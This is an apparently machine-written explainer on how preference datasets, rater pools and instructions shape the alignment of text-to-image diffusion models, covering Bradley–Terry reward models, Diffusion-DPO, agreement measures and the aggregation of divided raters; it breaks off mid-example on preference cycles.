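# How the choice of preference data and raters affects the alignment of image generators

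## How do human choices between images train an image generator?

Preference alignment adjusts a text-to-image model, which generates images from written prompts, using records of which images people preferred. Developers first train the model on a large collection of captioned images. In *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey of the field, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) point out that the images this model generates can be technically plausible and still miss parts of a complex description or the artistic nuance a user wanted.

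A further stage of training therefore uses preference pairs. A preference pair is two images made for the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person, the rater, preferred. All the raters behind a dataset form its rater pool, and those who contributed more labels may have more influence. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives an image and its prompt a single score, and then change the generator so that its images score higher. They can also train the generator directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Predicting the recorded choices, changing the generator's images and pleasing people outside the rater pool are separate achievements, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

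### From a prompt to a recorded choice

Whoever builds a preference dataset selects the prompts, the candidate images, the raters, their instructions, and the method for combining labels. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) documents all five decisions for HPD v2, a dataset of 798,090 choices, which makes it a convenient example.

Wu and colleagues took most of their prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that users had written for an image generator, and the rest from photo captions. The users' prompts favoured a few styles. About 28.5% contained the word "artstation", the name of an art website, and 15.0% named one illustrator, Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as single plain sentences. One prompt had asked for the goddess Isis as both a renaissance oil painting and a hyper-realist picture, after two named artists,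 and ChatGPT reduced it to a regal depiction of Isis. This spared raters from judging images against contradictory requests, but their labels also held less information about how people want particular styles to look. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts almost entirely left out some subjects, including logos and graphic design, so the data gives a reward model almost no direct evidence of what makes a good logo.

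Raters compared four candidate images for each training prompt. These came from the generators CogView2, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, though for some captions one of the four was a real photograph. A label records only how the images shown compare with each other. If all four generators draw hands badly, raters choosing among their images cannot favour a well-drawn hand.

Wu and colleagues hired 57 people to do the labelling and checking, while other datasets rely on visitors to a website or members of a chat server. The instructions matter as much as the people. Wu and colleagues told their raters to weigh how well an image matched the prompt against how good it looked, and to rank a clearly more attractive and less distorted image first even if another image matched the prompt better. The opposite rule would have led the same people to label the same images differently.

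The developer then converts the labels into training data. The raters ranked the four images for each prompt, and each ranking contains six pairs, so 107,515 rankings yielded 645,090 training choices. Six pairs from one ranking carry less information than six separate judgements, because one person made them together and they can never contradict each other. Ten raters ranked each group in the test set, but only one ranked each training group, so the training data don't show how anyone else would have ranked the same images. When a pair has several labels, the developer must also decide how to combine them. If seven of ten raters prefer an image, a majority vote records only a win, while a soft label of 0.7 keeps the split.

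### How a diffusion model generates an image

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. Training starts from a clean image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, write the noisy version at step t as

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε,

where the two coefficients shift from all image at t = 0 to all noise at the last step, T. A neural network learns to predict ε from the noisy image, the step and the prompt. To generate a new image, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a single model can supply both halves of a preference pair.

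### Fitting a score to the choices

The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that the chance of preferring one image to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For two images x and y made for the same prompt,

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Here r is the score and σ (without a subscript) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another image for the same prompt.

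To fit a reward model, developers minimise the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose the current scores give image A an 88% chance of being chosen over image B. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.13 and training widens the gap between the two images' scores by an amount proportional to 0.12. If the rater chose B, the loss is 2.13 and training narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.88. The less likely a choice is under the current scores, the more it changes them, whether the rater chose carefully or clicked at random.

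*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, shows that minimising this loss brings the predicted win probabilities as close as possible to the win rates in the data. If 70% of the labels for a pair favour x, the fitted score gap tends towards 0.85, regardless of which raters gave those labels.

Wu and colleagues trained their reward model, HPS v2, starting from CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. HPS v2 scores an image by taking the product of its vector and the prompt's vector, on a scale adjusted during training. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts two images' scores into the probability that a rater chooses one over the other. Training raised the share of comparisons in the HPD v2 test set in which the model picked the raters' choice from 65.1% to 83.3%. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because Wu and colleagues chose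 the training settings by their accuracy on that same test set. It also measures only how well the model predicts choices, since no generator has been changed at this point.

### Raising the score of generated images

Reward optimisation changes a generator, or its starting noise, so that its images score higher. Its usual objective has two parts:

maximise: average r(c, x) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref).

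The average is over prompts c and the images x that the tuned model p_θ generates for them. The second part penalizes the tuned model for differing from the original model p_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two models generate every image with the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. The coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

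For a fixed reward model this problem has an exact solution:

p(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c),

where Z(c) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each image keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. With β = 2, an advantage of one point makes an image 1.6 times as frequent relative to its rival as before; with β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4. A small β thus concentrates the output on a few high-scoring images, at the cost of diversity, and leaves more room for exploiting faults in the reward model. An image that the original model could never have generated stays impossible at any β.

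Developers can tune the network's weights to raise scores, which changes the output for every later user. Lee and colleagues retrain the model on its own images, counting each image in proportion to its score. Reinforcement learning treats every denoising step as a decision and makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. It works with any score, including one from a program that supplies no gradients. CLIP-based reward models do supply gradients, so developers can also calculate directly which change to the weights would raise the score. This is more efficient, but Liu and colleagues link it to a risk of high-scoring images of lower quality. The reinforcement-learning method DPOK includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but its close relative DDPO does not.

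A reward model trained on millions of human choices can still become unreliable once a generator is tuned to maximise its score. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare images without knowing which models generated them. The researchers, who work for the company behind the site, removed careless voters and poor prompts, then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to about 5 million pairs from more than 100 generators. When they tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev to maximise this model's score, the score kept rising, but the quality of the images soon levelled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore, an older public reward model. The faults they observed in this kind of tuning included garbled text that nobody had requested and photographic realism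 in answer to prompts for cartoons.

Ban and colleagues then added separate checks for faithfulness to the prompt and for known faults. With these, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on another scale, and a 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. This is good evidence that Arena's visitors prefer the new images. But the training votes also came from Arena's visitors, so the gain doesn't show whether other people would prefer them too.

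Methods such as ReNO and DNO leave the model's weights unchanged and optimise the starting noise instead. They generate an image, compute how its score depends on the noise, adjust the noise and repeat. Each image takes longer to generate, but the model needs no retraining, and different users could in principle use different reward models.

Best-of-n selection is simpler still. The program generates n images from n random starting noises, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 9, the chosen image lies on average at the 90th percentile of scores for the model's images for that prompt. Because the original model generates every candidate, the chosen image can stray only so far from the model's usual output. This also limits the benefit, since if all nine images are flawed, the chosen one will be too.

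### Training the generator on the pairs directly

Diffusion-DPO does not use a separate reward model. Wallace and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for language models. The Stable Diffusion 3 team applied it to their large base models.

The derivation starts from the exact solution given above. Solving that equation for the score gives

r(c, x) = β log(p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)) + β log Z(c).

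Any tuned model therefore implicitly scores an image by how much more probable it makes that image than the original model did. The term with Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two images for the same prompt. The generator is then the only unknown in the loss.

Diffusion models add a difficulty. The probability of a finished image depends on every sequence of denoising steps that could have led to it, and nobody can sum over all of these in practice. Diffusion-DPO replaces the sum with an upper bound on the loss, which training can estimate from one randomly chosen step per pair. At that step it compares errors in predicting noise. For each image, let

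D = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(xₜ, t, c)‖²,

where ε is the noise that training added, ε_θ the tuned model's prediction of it and ε_ref the original model's. With the step weight ωₜ that *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) includes, the loss is the average of

−log σ(−β T ωₜ [D(winner) − D(loser)]).

The loss falls when the tuned model denoises the preferred image better than the original did, which makes D(winner) negative, or denoises the rejected image worse, which makes D(loser) positive. Subtracting the original model's error keeps an image from gaining an advantage just because it is easy to denoise. T compensates for using one step instead of all of them, and ωₜ sets how much each noise level counts. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the original model is enough to fit the label, so the tuned model stays closer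 to its starting point.

Suppose both errors were 0.10 under the original model, and tuning lowers the winner's to 0.09 and raises the loser's to 0.11. The bracket is then −0.02. If βTωₜ equals 100, the implied probability of the rater's choice is σ(2), or 88%. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, it also falls if the model becomes worse at denoising both images, as long as it worsens more on the loser.

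Pham and colleagues show that this loss is the loss of a binary classifier that predicts which image the rater picked. A low loss therefore means that the generator's weights fit the recorded choices among stored images. Determining whether newly generated images improve requires a separate test.

The two routes depend on the candidate images in different ways. A reward model can score images that no rater saw, but those scores may be wrong. Diffusion-DPO learns only from the images in the dataset, which other models may have generated. Liu and colleagues consider Diffusion-DPO highly sensitive to a mismatch between those images and the output of the model being trained, and they note that most public preference datasets consist of images from variants of Stable Diffusion. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* makes a similar point about reward models, which can be fitted to pairs from any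 source but score the tuned generator's images more reliably when the pairs resemble those images.

### Measures of agreement

Studies of preference data use four measures to compare raters with each other or with a model.

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two raters, or a rater and a model, choose the same image. It depends heavily on which images are compared. In the HPD v2 test set, raters agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, which scored lowest in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but on only 65.2% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

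Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement of two raters for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each chose at random with their usual frequencies. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs and each picks the left image half the time, the expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.4.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters per image pair. It calculates the share of rater pairs who agree on each image pair, averages these shares, and corrects for chance using how often each label occurs across all ratings. Suppose three raters are unanimous on half the image pairs and split two to one on the rest. The average agreement is then two thirds, and if left and right win equally often, kappa is 0.33.

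Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same images. It is the number of image pairs that both rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If two raters rank four images and differ only in swapping two adjacent images, five pairs match and one does not, so tau is 0.67. The agreement rate for those rankings is 83%, so a tau from one study and a percentage from another need converting to the same measure before they are compared.

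## Who were the raters, what were they asked, and how often did they agree?

Preference labels for generated images come mainly from contractors, from people who use an image generator on a website or chat server, and from mobile app users who answer a few short questions at a time. Contractors labelled HPD v2, the example in the previous section. They also labelled the 136,892 pairs that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected for *ImageReward*. ImageReward is strictly the name of the reward model trained on these pairs, but Wu and colleagues use it for the dataset too. For *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) gathered over two million votes through mobile apps. Both authors work for Rapidata, which sells this kind of labelling.

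The table compares six rater pools. The entries for HPD v1 and Pick-a-Pic come from a comparison by Wu and colleagues, and a dash marks what that comparison does not cover. HPD v1 is an earlier dataset by several of the researchers who made HPD v2. The averages are the number of labels divided by the number of raters.

| Dataset | Who the raters were | Number of raters | Labels | Average per rater | Published demographics |
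|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | Users of Discord, a chat platform | — | about 25,000 choices | — | — |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web application | — | about 584,000 choices | — | — |
| ImageReward | Contractors from a labelling company | not given | 136,892 pairs | unknown | education only |
| HPD v2 | Contractors | 50, plus 7 checkers | 798,090 choices | about 16,000 | age, sex, education, employment |
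| Rapidata study | Users of mobile apps | 144,292 | over 2 million votes | about 15 | location, self-reported age and gender |
| Arena votes | Visitors to a website | not given | about 5 million pairs | unknown | none |

### The contractors

Of the 57 people who worked on HPD v2, 13 were aged 18 to 25, 37 were between 25 and 35, and seven were 35 or older. Thirty-two were women and 25 were men. Most had a college education, and 35 worked full time. Wu and colleagues don't give the workers' nationality, but they quote pay in yuan and warn raters about errors in machine-translated prompts, which suggests that the raters worked in Chinese.

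According to the paper's checklist, raters earned 20 yuan an hour, a little under three US dollars at 2023 exchange rates, and checkers earned 25 yuan. But the paper's datasheet, a standard form that describes a dataset, says the raters preferred not to disclose their pay, so their hourly figure deserves some caution.

Candidates first learned the requirements and the labelling software, then ranked 300 groups of images as an entry test. The checkers compared each candidate's top choices with their own rankings. Because preference is subjective, Wu and colleagues set no fixed pass mark, and candidates who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices adequately. Of all candidates, 61% were hired, and spot tests continued afterwards. One table in the paper lists these raters as experts, but the text describes them as average people without special training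 in art.

Wu and colleagues did not record which rater made which choice. They know the raters' ages and sexes, but nobody can use the dataset to check whether women chose differently from men or whether one rater had unusual taste. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may carry the biases of these 57 people.

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues recruited raters through a professional labelling company and paid what they call market wages. They report that 95.8% of the raters had at least a college-level education, but they don't give the number of raters, their ages or their sex. Their entry test was stricter than the one for HPD v2. Candidates studied the instructions and then labelled test images, and the researchers rejected candidates who disagreed too often with them and with the other raters. Inspectors double-checked each annotation and sent invalid ones to another rater.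 As in the HPD v2 training set, one person normally labelled each prompt.

Agreement tests like this remove careless candidates, but they also remove careful ones whose taste differs from the researchers'. Xu and colleagues similarly tested their reward model on 466 prompts from raters who agreed more often with the researchers. The model's 65.1% accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts the preferences of people the researchers selected partly for agreeing with them. Its accuracy for the other raters could be lower.

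### Website visitors and app users

The users who judged images for HPD v1 and Pick-a-Pic had supplied the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted, while a contractor has to guess what a stranger meant. But Xu and colleagues criticise such data as noisy clicks made without consistent standards, and Wu and colleagues point out that anonymous users make it hard to control quality or study bias. For example, Wu and colleagues report that 34.9% of the entries in Pick-a-Pic use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times, although such prompts are only 4.7% of the distinct ones. This pattern could come from a few persistent users or from many people trying the same popular prompts.

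Arena's visitors are the largest source of labels in the table and among the least documented. Ban and colleagues used votes from April 2025 to June 2026. They describe the resulting pairs and how they trained the reward model, but not how many people voted, how many votes each person cast or where the voters lived. They also don't explain how they identified careless voters. A filter based on response times would mostly remove people who clicked without looking, while one based on disagreement with other voters would also remove people with minority tastes.

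The Rapidata study had by far the largest documented pool, with participants from 145 countries. The distribution system supplied their location, and they reported their own age and gender. A large share gave no gender or chose a category other than man or woman. Compared with the world's population, the pool had too many people from Africa, slightly too many from Europe, and too few from Asia and North America. Younger people also took part more often. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen argue that such a diverse pool greatly reduces the risk of bias.

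The evidence supports the weaker claim that the pool is far more international than a team of contractors. People who answer questions in mobile apps may still differ from others in their countries in ways that age, gender and continent don't capture. The study also doesn't compare the choices of different groups, so it doesn't show how much the wider recruitment changed the result. The authors' employer has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the change was large.

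Participants took 12.5 seconds on average to complete a session of up to three preference questions, or about four seconds per question in a full session. Anyone who answered faster than a set minimum had to wait five seconds before continuing. Some sessions included a question with an obvious answer, and participants who got it wrong could be excluded. These checks catch random clicking, but participants can pass them and still only glance at two similar images.

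### How much one rater can count

In ordinary reward-model training every label has the same weight, so a rater's influence grows with the number of labels they contribute. Let wᵢ be the share of the labels that rater i gave. A useful summary is the effective number of raters,

N = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …).

N is the number of equally active raters whose average taste would vary as much from one recruitment to the next as the average taste in the dataset would. If 50 raters contribute equally, N is 50. If five of them give half the labels and the other 45 share the rest equally, N falls to 18.

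HPD v2's effective number of raters is at most 50 unless the checkers also contributed labels, and it may be much lower. Outsiders can't calculate it without a record of who made each choice. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen don't publish the distribution of votes per person either, but their pool is so large that an uneven distribution matters less. Even if 1% of participants had cast half the votes, the effective number would be about 5,700.

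Having more raters makes the average less dependent on a few individuals, but it doesn't correct for a preference that most of the raters share and most other people don't. Ten thousand visitors to a website for comparing AI models may still prefer different images than people who would never visit it.

### What the raters had to judge

Contractors for HPD v2 received a short guide that encouraged personal preference but gave rules for some conflicts between criteria. A clearly more attractive and less distorted image should rank first even if another one matches the prompt better. In one of the guide's examples, the prompt is for a cat with two horns on its head. The first image shows elf ears instead of horns, while the second has severe structural faults, repeated elements and blur. Raters were to rank the first image higher.

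When two images look about equally good, raters following the guide rank the one that better matches the prompt higher. For a prompt about a mouse working as a mechanic, for example, raters with no personal favourite should pay attention to the word "mechanic".

ImageReward's raters first assigned the prompt to a category and marked any problems with it. They then rated each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, fidelity and match to the prompt, and ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies, blur, and sexual or violent content. They ranked the images last, and could not submit a ranking that contradicted their ratings. At most two images could share a rank.

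Xu and colleagues also told raters to put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of match to the prompt in most conflicts. An image that matches the prompt clearly better can still win if it is only slightly worse on those two criteria, has no malformed bodies and avoids sensitive subjects. Both sets of instructions can therefore reward a well-made image that leaves out part of the request. If a prompt asks for three cups, a good picture of two may beat a badly distorted picture of three, although a user who needs exactly three would probably choose the distorted one.

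The HPD v2 and ImageReward instructions differ mainly in what they count as quality. The HPD v2 guide gives much of the weight to beauty, including the rater's personal sense of it. In ImageReward's guide, fidelity means mainly that things have their proper form, so a unicorn with two horns or a Spider-Man with more than two legs counts as an error. ImageReward also has a separate criterion for harm, and raters should rank a less toxic image above one that matches the prompt better. A beautiful but disturbing picture could therefore rank first under the HPD v2 guide and last under ImageReward's.

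Raters' language and culture also affected how they could apply these rules. The ImageReward guide covers prompts full of Western cultural references and artists' names. Raters had a Chinese machine translation, and Xu and colleagues advised them to search for example images. If an unfamiliar term did not seem to affect the scoring, raters could ignore it and judge the image as a whole. A label for an image in a named painter's style may therefore come from someone who had just looked the painter up or had ignored the name. The guide also says that people often consider nudity inappropriate, "especially in the Chinese cultural environment". It permits nudity where the prompt calls for art, but not in pictures of real people.

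Rapidata's participants answered one of three questions: which image they preferred, which was more plausible and had fewer odd or impossible-looking things, or which better reflected the caption. Only those answering the third question saw the prompt, translated if their phone used another language. The preference votes therefore measure how much people liked an image without knowing its prompt.

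Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen asked all three questions about the same images, so their results show how much the wording can matter. Based on win rates calculated from the published scores, Flux.1 beat DALL-E 3 in about 55% of votes on preference but only about 51% on match to the caption. Stable Diffusion came last of the four generators on both questions but second on plausibility. A developer who trained a reward model on the plausibility votes instead of the preference votes would therefore end up favouring Stable Diffusion over DALL-E 3 rather than the reverse.

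### How often the raters agreed

Three of the studies measured how often people chose the same image. In the most recent, *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), Li, Han and colleagues had three people judge pairs of images from a generator before and after further training.

| Who judged | What they compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, two raters | 778 pairs for 40 prompts | 65.3% |
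| ImageReward, two researchers | the same pairs | 71.2% |
| HPD v2, two raters | 15,300 pairs for 400 prompts, from nine generators and some photographs | 78.1% |
| Li and colleagues, two raters | 400 pairs, leaving out any that either rater called a tie | 83.8% |

It would be wrong to conclude that the HPD v2 raters were more careful or more alike than those for ImageReward. The rate depends heavily on how close the compared images are in quality. Suppose a share q of the rater pool prefers one image of a pair. Two raters drawn at random both choose it with probability q², and both choose the other with probability (1 − q)², so the expected agreement is

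A = q² + (1 − q)².

If raters are evenly split between two images, two raters picked at random agree half the time. A 70–30 split gives 58% agreement, and a 90–10 split gives 82%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 between the two images' scores corresponds to 61% agreement, a gap of 2 to 79%, and a gap of 3 to 91%. The same people following the same instructions will therefore agree more when they compare a good image with a bad one than when they compare two of similar quality.

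In the HPD v2 test set, for example, agreement was 93.1% for comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, and 61.6% for those between FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP. Raters agreed on 90.2% of comparisons between real photographs and GLIDE's images, but on only 65.8% when the other image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0.

The 78.1% average covers nine generators, some strong and some weak. Only four of them also supplied images for the training set, and agreement across the six pairings of those four averages 65.1%. Agreement for ImageReward, whose images came from Stable Diffusion, is almost the same at 65.3%, so most of the apparent difference between the two rater pools seems to come from the images. The 65% figure is also a better guide than 78% to the reliability of HPD v2's training labels, since each label records one person's choice between images from these four generators or an occasional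 photograph.

The 83.8% agreement in the study by Li and colleagues has other causes. Their raters could declare a tie, and leaving ties out removes many of the pairs on which people would otherwise have guessed. Many of the prompts also made exact demands. One fifth described arrangements of coloured shapes, and others tested counting, positions or written text. When a prompt asks for three red circles and only one image contains three, raters can agree even if their tastes differ. The same three people would probably have agreed less often with no tie option and more prompts about mood or style.

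### Comparing reward models with people

Researchers often use human agreement as a benchmark for reward models, which requires both figures to describe the same task. Wu and colleagues list the 65.3% for ImageReward's raters beside the accuracy of several reward models on ImageReward's test set. The human figure comes from the separate set of 40 prompts, while the models' figures come from the 466 test prompts. Their own model, HPS v2, scores 65.7%, which makes it look slightly better than a person, but the comparison would be unfair if the images in one set were closer in quality than those in the other.

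The other figures in that column largely match those that Xu and colleagues published. Both papers give 65.1% for the ImageReward model. Wu and colleagues' values are 0.4 percentage points higher for HPS (the predecessor of HPS v2) and 0.1 points higher for PickScore, differences too small to affect any conclusion.

Both papers include a puzzling figure for human agreement. Xu and colleagues report that a single rater agreed with the majority of raters on only 53.9% of pairs, less often than with another individual. This is impossible if everyone judges the same pairs and no vote is tied. A randomly chosen rater would then side with the majority with probability q, which is at least one half, and two raters chosen independently would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never larger than q. Ties or missing labels might explain the result, but the paper gives no explanation, so 53.9%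 is a poor benchmark for any model.

On the HPD v2 test set, HPS v2 predicts preferences with 83.3% accuracy, slightly below the 85.0% rate at which Wu and colleagues found that one person agrees with the average ranking. They compare the model's accuracy with the 78.1% agreement between two individuals, and suggest that a model trained on many people can predict preferences better than one person does. The 85.0% figure is probably the right comparison, because the model seems to have been tested against combined labels. Its accuracies for individual pairs of generators are all whole multiples of 0.25%, as one would expect if each of the 400 prompts had a single combined label. Such a label is easier to predict than one person's choice, because averaging removes much of the individual variation.

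Even a correctly matched agreement rate does not show how disagreement is distributed across pairs. An average of 65.3% could mean that raters split 78 to 22 on every pair, so each pair has a clear majority preference to learn. It could also mean that raters are unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which have no majority. Several labels for each pair would distinguish these cases. But the same people would have to judge the same pairs more than once to show whether a split reflects stable differences in taste or inconsistency, which Wu and colleagues admit they usually cannot tell apart.

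## What does a model learn from raters who disagree?

Developers who fit a reward model to everyone's labels together get one score per image, even if two groups of raters want opposite things. Suppose group A contributes 70% of the labels for a pair and chooses a stylised image, x, over a plain one, y, 80% of the time. Group B contributes the other 30% and chooses x only 10% of the time. The share of all labels that favour x is then

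0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

The fitted Bradley–Terry score gap is ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36, a slight preference for x. Group A's labels alone would give a gap of 1.39, and group B's would give a gap of −2.20. The combined score is therefore close to indifference, although both groups have clear preferences.

If group A contributes only 40% of the labels, the share for x falls to 38% and the gap becomes −0.49. The model now scores the plain image higher, even though each group's preferences are the same as before. The ranking reverses when group A contributes 4/7 of the labels, or about 57%, so a modest change in recruitment can change which image the model scores higher.

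### From a small majority to nearly every image

Reward optimisation can turn a slight preference into a nearly uniform output. The exact solution given earlier implies that tuning multiplies the ratio of x to y in the model's output by exp(0.36/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. The table assumes that the original model generates x and y equally often and, for simplicity, nothing else.

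| Penalty weight β | Share of x after tuning | Chance that four images include at least one y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 10% |

If each user receives only one image, generating mostly x is defensible, because x wins 59% of comparisons with y in this pool. The drawback is clearer when users ask for four images and pick a favourite. With a weight of 1, most people in group B would find a plain image among the four, but with a weight of 0.1 only one in ten would.

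Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed this effect for language models in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They show that the tuned model reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the original model generates the options equally often. Without any penalty, even a 51% majority makes the fully tuned model generate the majority's choice every time. A perfectly accurate reward model would not prevent this, because the problem comes from maximising the score.

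The result also depends on how often the original model generated x. If that share was 20%, tuning would raise it to 26% with a penalty weight of 1 and to 90% with a weight of 0.1. A weaker penalty lets tuning amplify the majority's preference instead of preserving the original model's tendencies. All these figures describe the end point of training, so developers who stop early will see a smaller change.

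Image generators can lose variety when they are tuned to raise a reward model's score. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev to score higher under HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on HPD v2. They then tested it on prompts that named particular styles, faces, layouts or lighting. On their measure of style coverage, the original model scored 0.179. It scored 0.130 after tuning with the reinforcement-learning method DanceGRPO and 0.044 after tuning with another, Flow-GRPO. The tuned models also generated nearly identical faces for prompts for different people, and failed to produce black-and-white pictures when prompted to.

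Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to biases in the reward model, such as higher scores for smooth, glossy images. Their results are also consistent with tuning that amplifies a majority taste, but they did not vary the raters, so they can't tell whether the biases came from a taste most raters shared or from a fault in the reward model. Raising the score doesn't always reduce variety. Their method, which corrects the reward model's bias before tuning, raised both the HPS-v2.1 score and style coverage above the original model's.

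### Unsure raters and divided raters

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two options reveal only the pooled rate, however many labels a developer collects. The next table gives four very different rater pools that would each produce a pooled rate of 59%. In the last one, raters who see no difference guess because they have to choose on the form.

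| The raters | Share of labels for x | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses x 59% of the time | 59% | 48% | 48% |
| 59% always choose x and 41% always choose y | 59% | 48% | 0% |
| Groups A and B from the example | 59% | 48% | 28% |
| 18% always choose x and the rest guess | 59% | 48% | 41% |

The right response depends on which of these pools a developer has. If everyone is unsure, the developer can safely average more labels. If the raters split into two firm camps, a different image would serve some users better. If most people see no difference, it hardly matters which image the generator favours.

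Asking the same people again distinguishes most of these cases. Suppose each rater chooses x with some probability p, which can differ between raters. The chance that two different raters disagree, minus the chance that one rater gives two different answers, is twice the variance of p across the pool. This difference is 21 percentage points in the two-group example. It would be zero if every rater had the same p, however unsure they were.

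Repeated labels don't distinguish a rater who wavers between two appealing images from one who sees no difference and guesses, unless the form also has a tie option. Saravanan and colleagues simulated raters whose responses called for averaging, personalisation or further questions. With ordinary labels alone, a program chose the right approach about as often as it would by chance. It needed both repeated labels and a tie option to recognise all three cases reliably. They tested this only on synthetic data built to match their assumptions.

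One of those assumptions, that a rater's two answers are independent once the rater's taste is fixed, may fail with images because people remember pictures. Someone who recognises a pair may repeat their first answer, which would make raters' preferences look firmer than they are. Raters may also disagree consistently because one of them misunderstands an instruction every time, rather than because their tastes differ.

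The ten rankings of each group of test images in HPD v2 give an estimate of how divided its raters are on each pair. But they can't be used to tell whether the raters have different tastes or just label inconsistently, because the dataset doesn't identify raters or include repeated labels from the same rater.

Knowing which rater gave each label would help even if no one judged the same pair of images twice. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to estimate the variation between raters from pairs of labels that the same person gave on different questions. Suppose two prompts each offer the same kind of choice between a stylised and a plain image. In the two-group example, a rater picks the stylised image both times with probability 45%. If all raters had the same taste, the probability would be 35%. The difference arises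 because some people consistently prefer stylised images.

### Equal labels or equal raters

Suppose groups A and B have equally many raters, and A supplies 70% of the labels only because its members do more work. Giving equal weight to each rater instead of each label changes the share for x to

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45,

and the plain image now scores higher. To make this change, a developer divides each label's weight by the number of labels its rater contributed, which again requires rater identities.

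With this correction, someone who labelled three pairs counts as much as someone who labelled three thousand, so a few careless choices by an occasional rater can have a large effect. Weighting raters equally also doesn't represent users equally, because the raters may differ from the people who will use the generator.

Shirali and colleagues propose averaging the groups' scores instead of their choices, with each person counting equally. Different sets of scores can fit the same choices, and Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' scores ranks the options the same way for all of those sets. This excludes maximising the score of the least satisfied group, because choices reveal only the gaps between a group's scores and so can't show which group is worse off. The researchers accept that a policymaker might still give some people more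 weight, and regard this as a social question more than a technical one.

Averaging scores can give a different winner from counting labels. If group A makes up 60% of the raters and everyone labels equally often, x wins 52% of the choices. But the average score gap is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 2.20 = −0.05, which favours y because group B's preference is stronger. If every rater instead chose x 52% of the time, the anonymous labels would be the same but the average score would favour x. No method can therefore recover the average from such labels, and Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous model of how scores lead to choices. Their average also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that people who choose more consistently care more, though someone might always pick the same image because of a trivial difference.

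### Cycles and the Borda count

With three or more images, a divided pool can have preferences that no set of scores reproduces. Suppose three equally large groups compare a watercolour, a photograph and a cartoon of the same subject:

- The first group prefers the watercolour to the photograph, and the photograph to the cartoon.
- The second prefers the photograph to the cartoon, and the cartoon to the watercolour.
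- The third prefers the cartoon to the watercolour, and the watercolour to the photograph.

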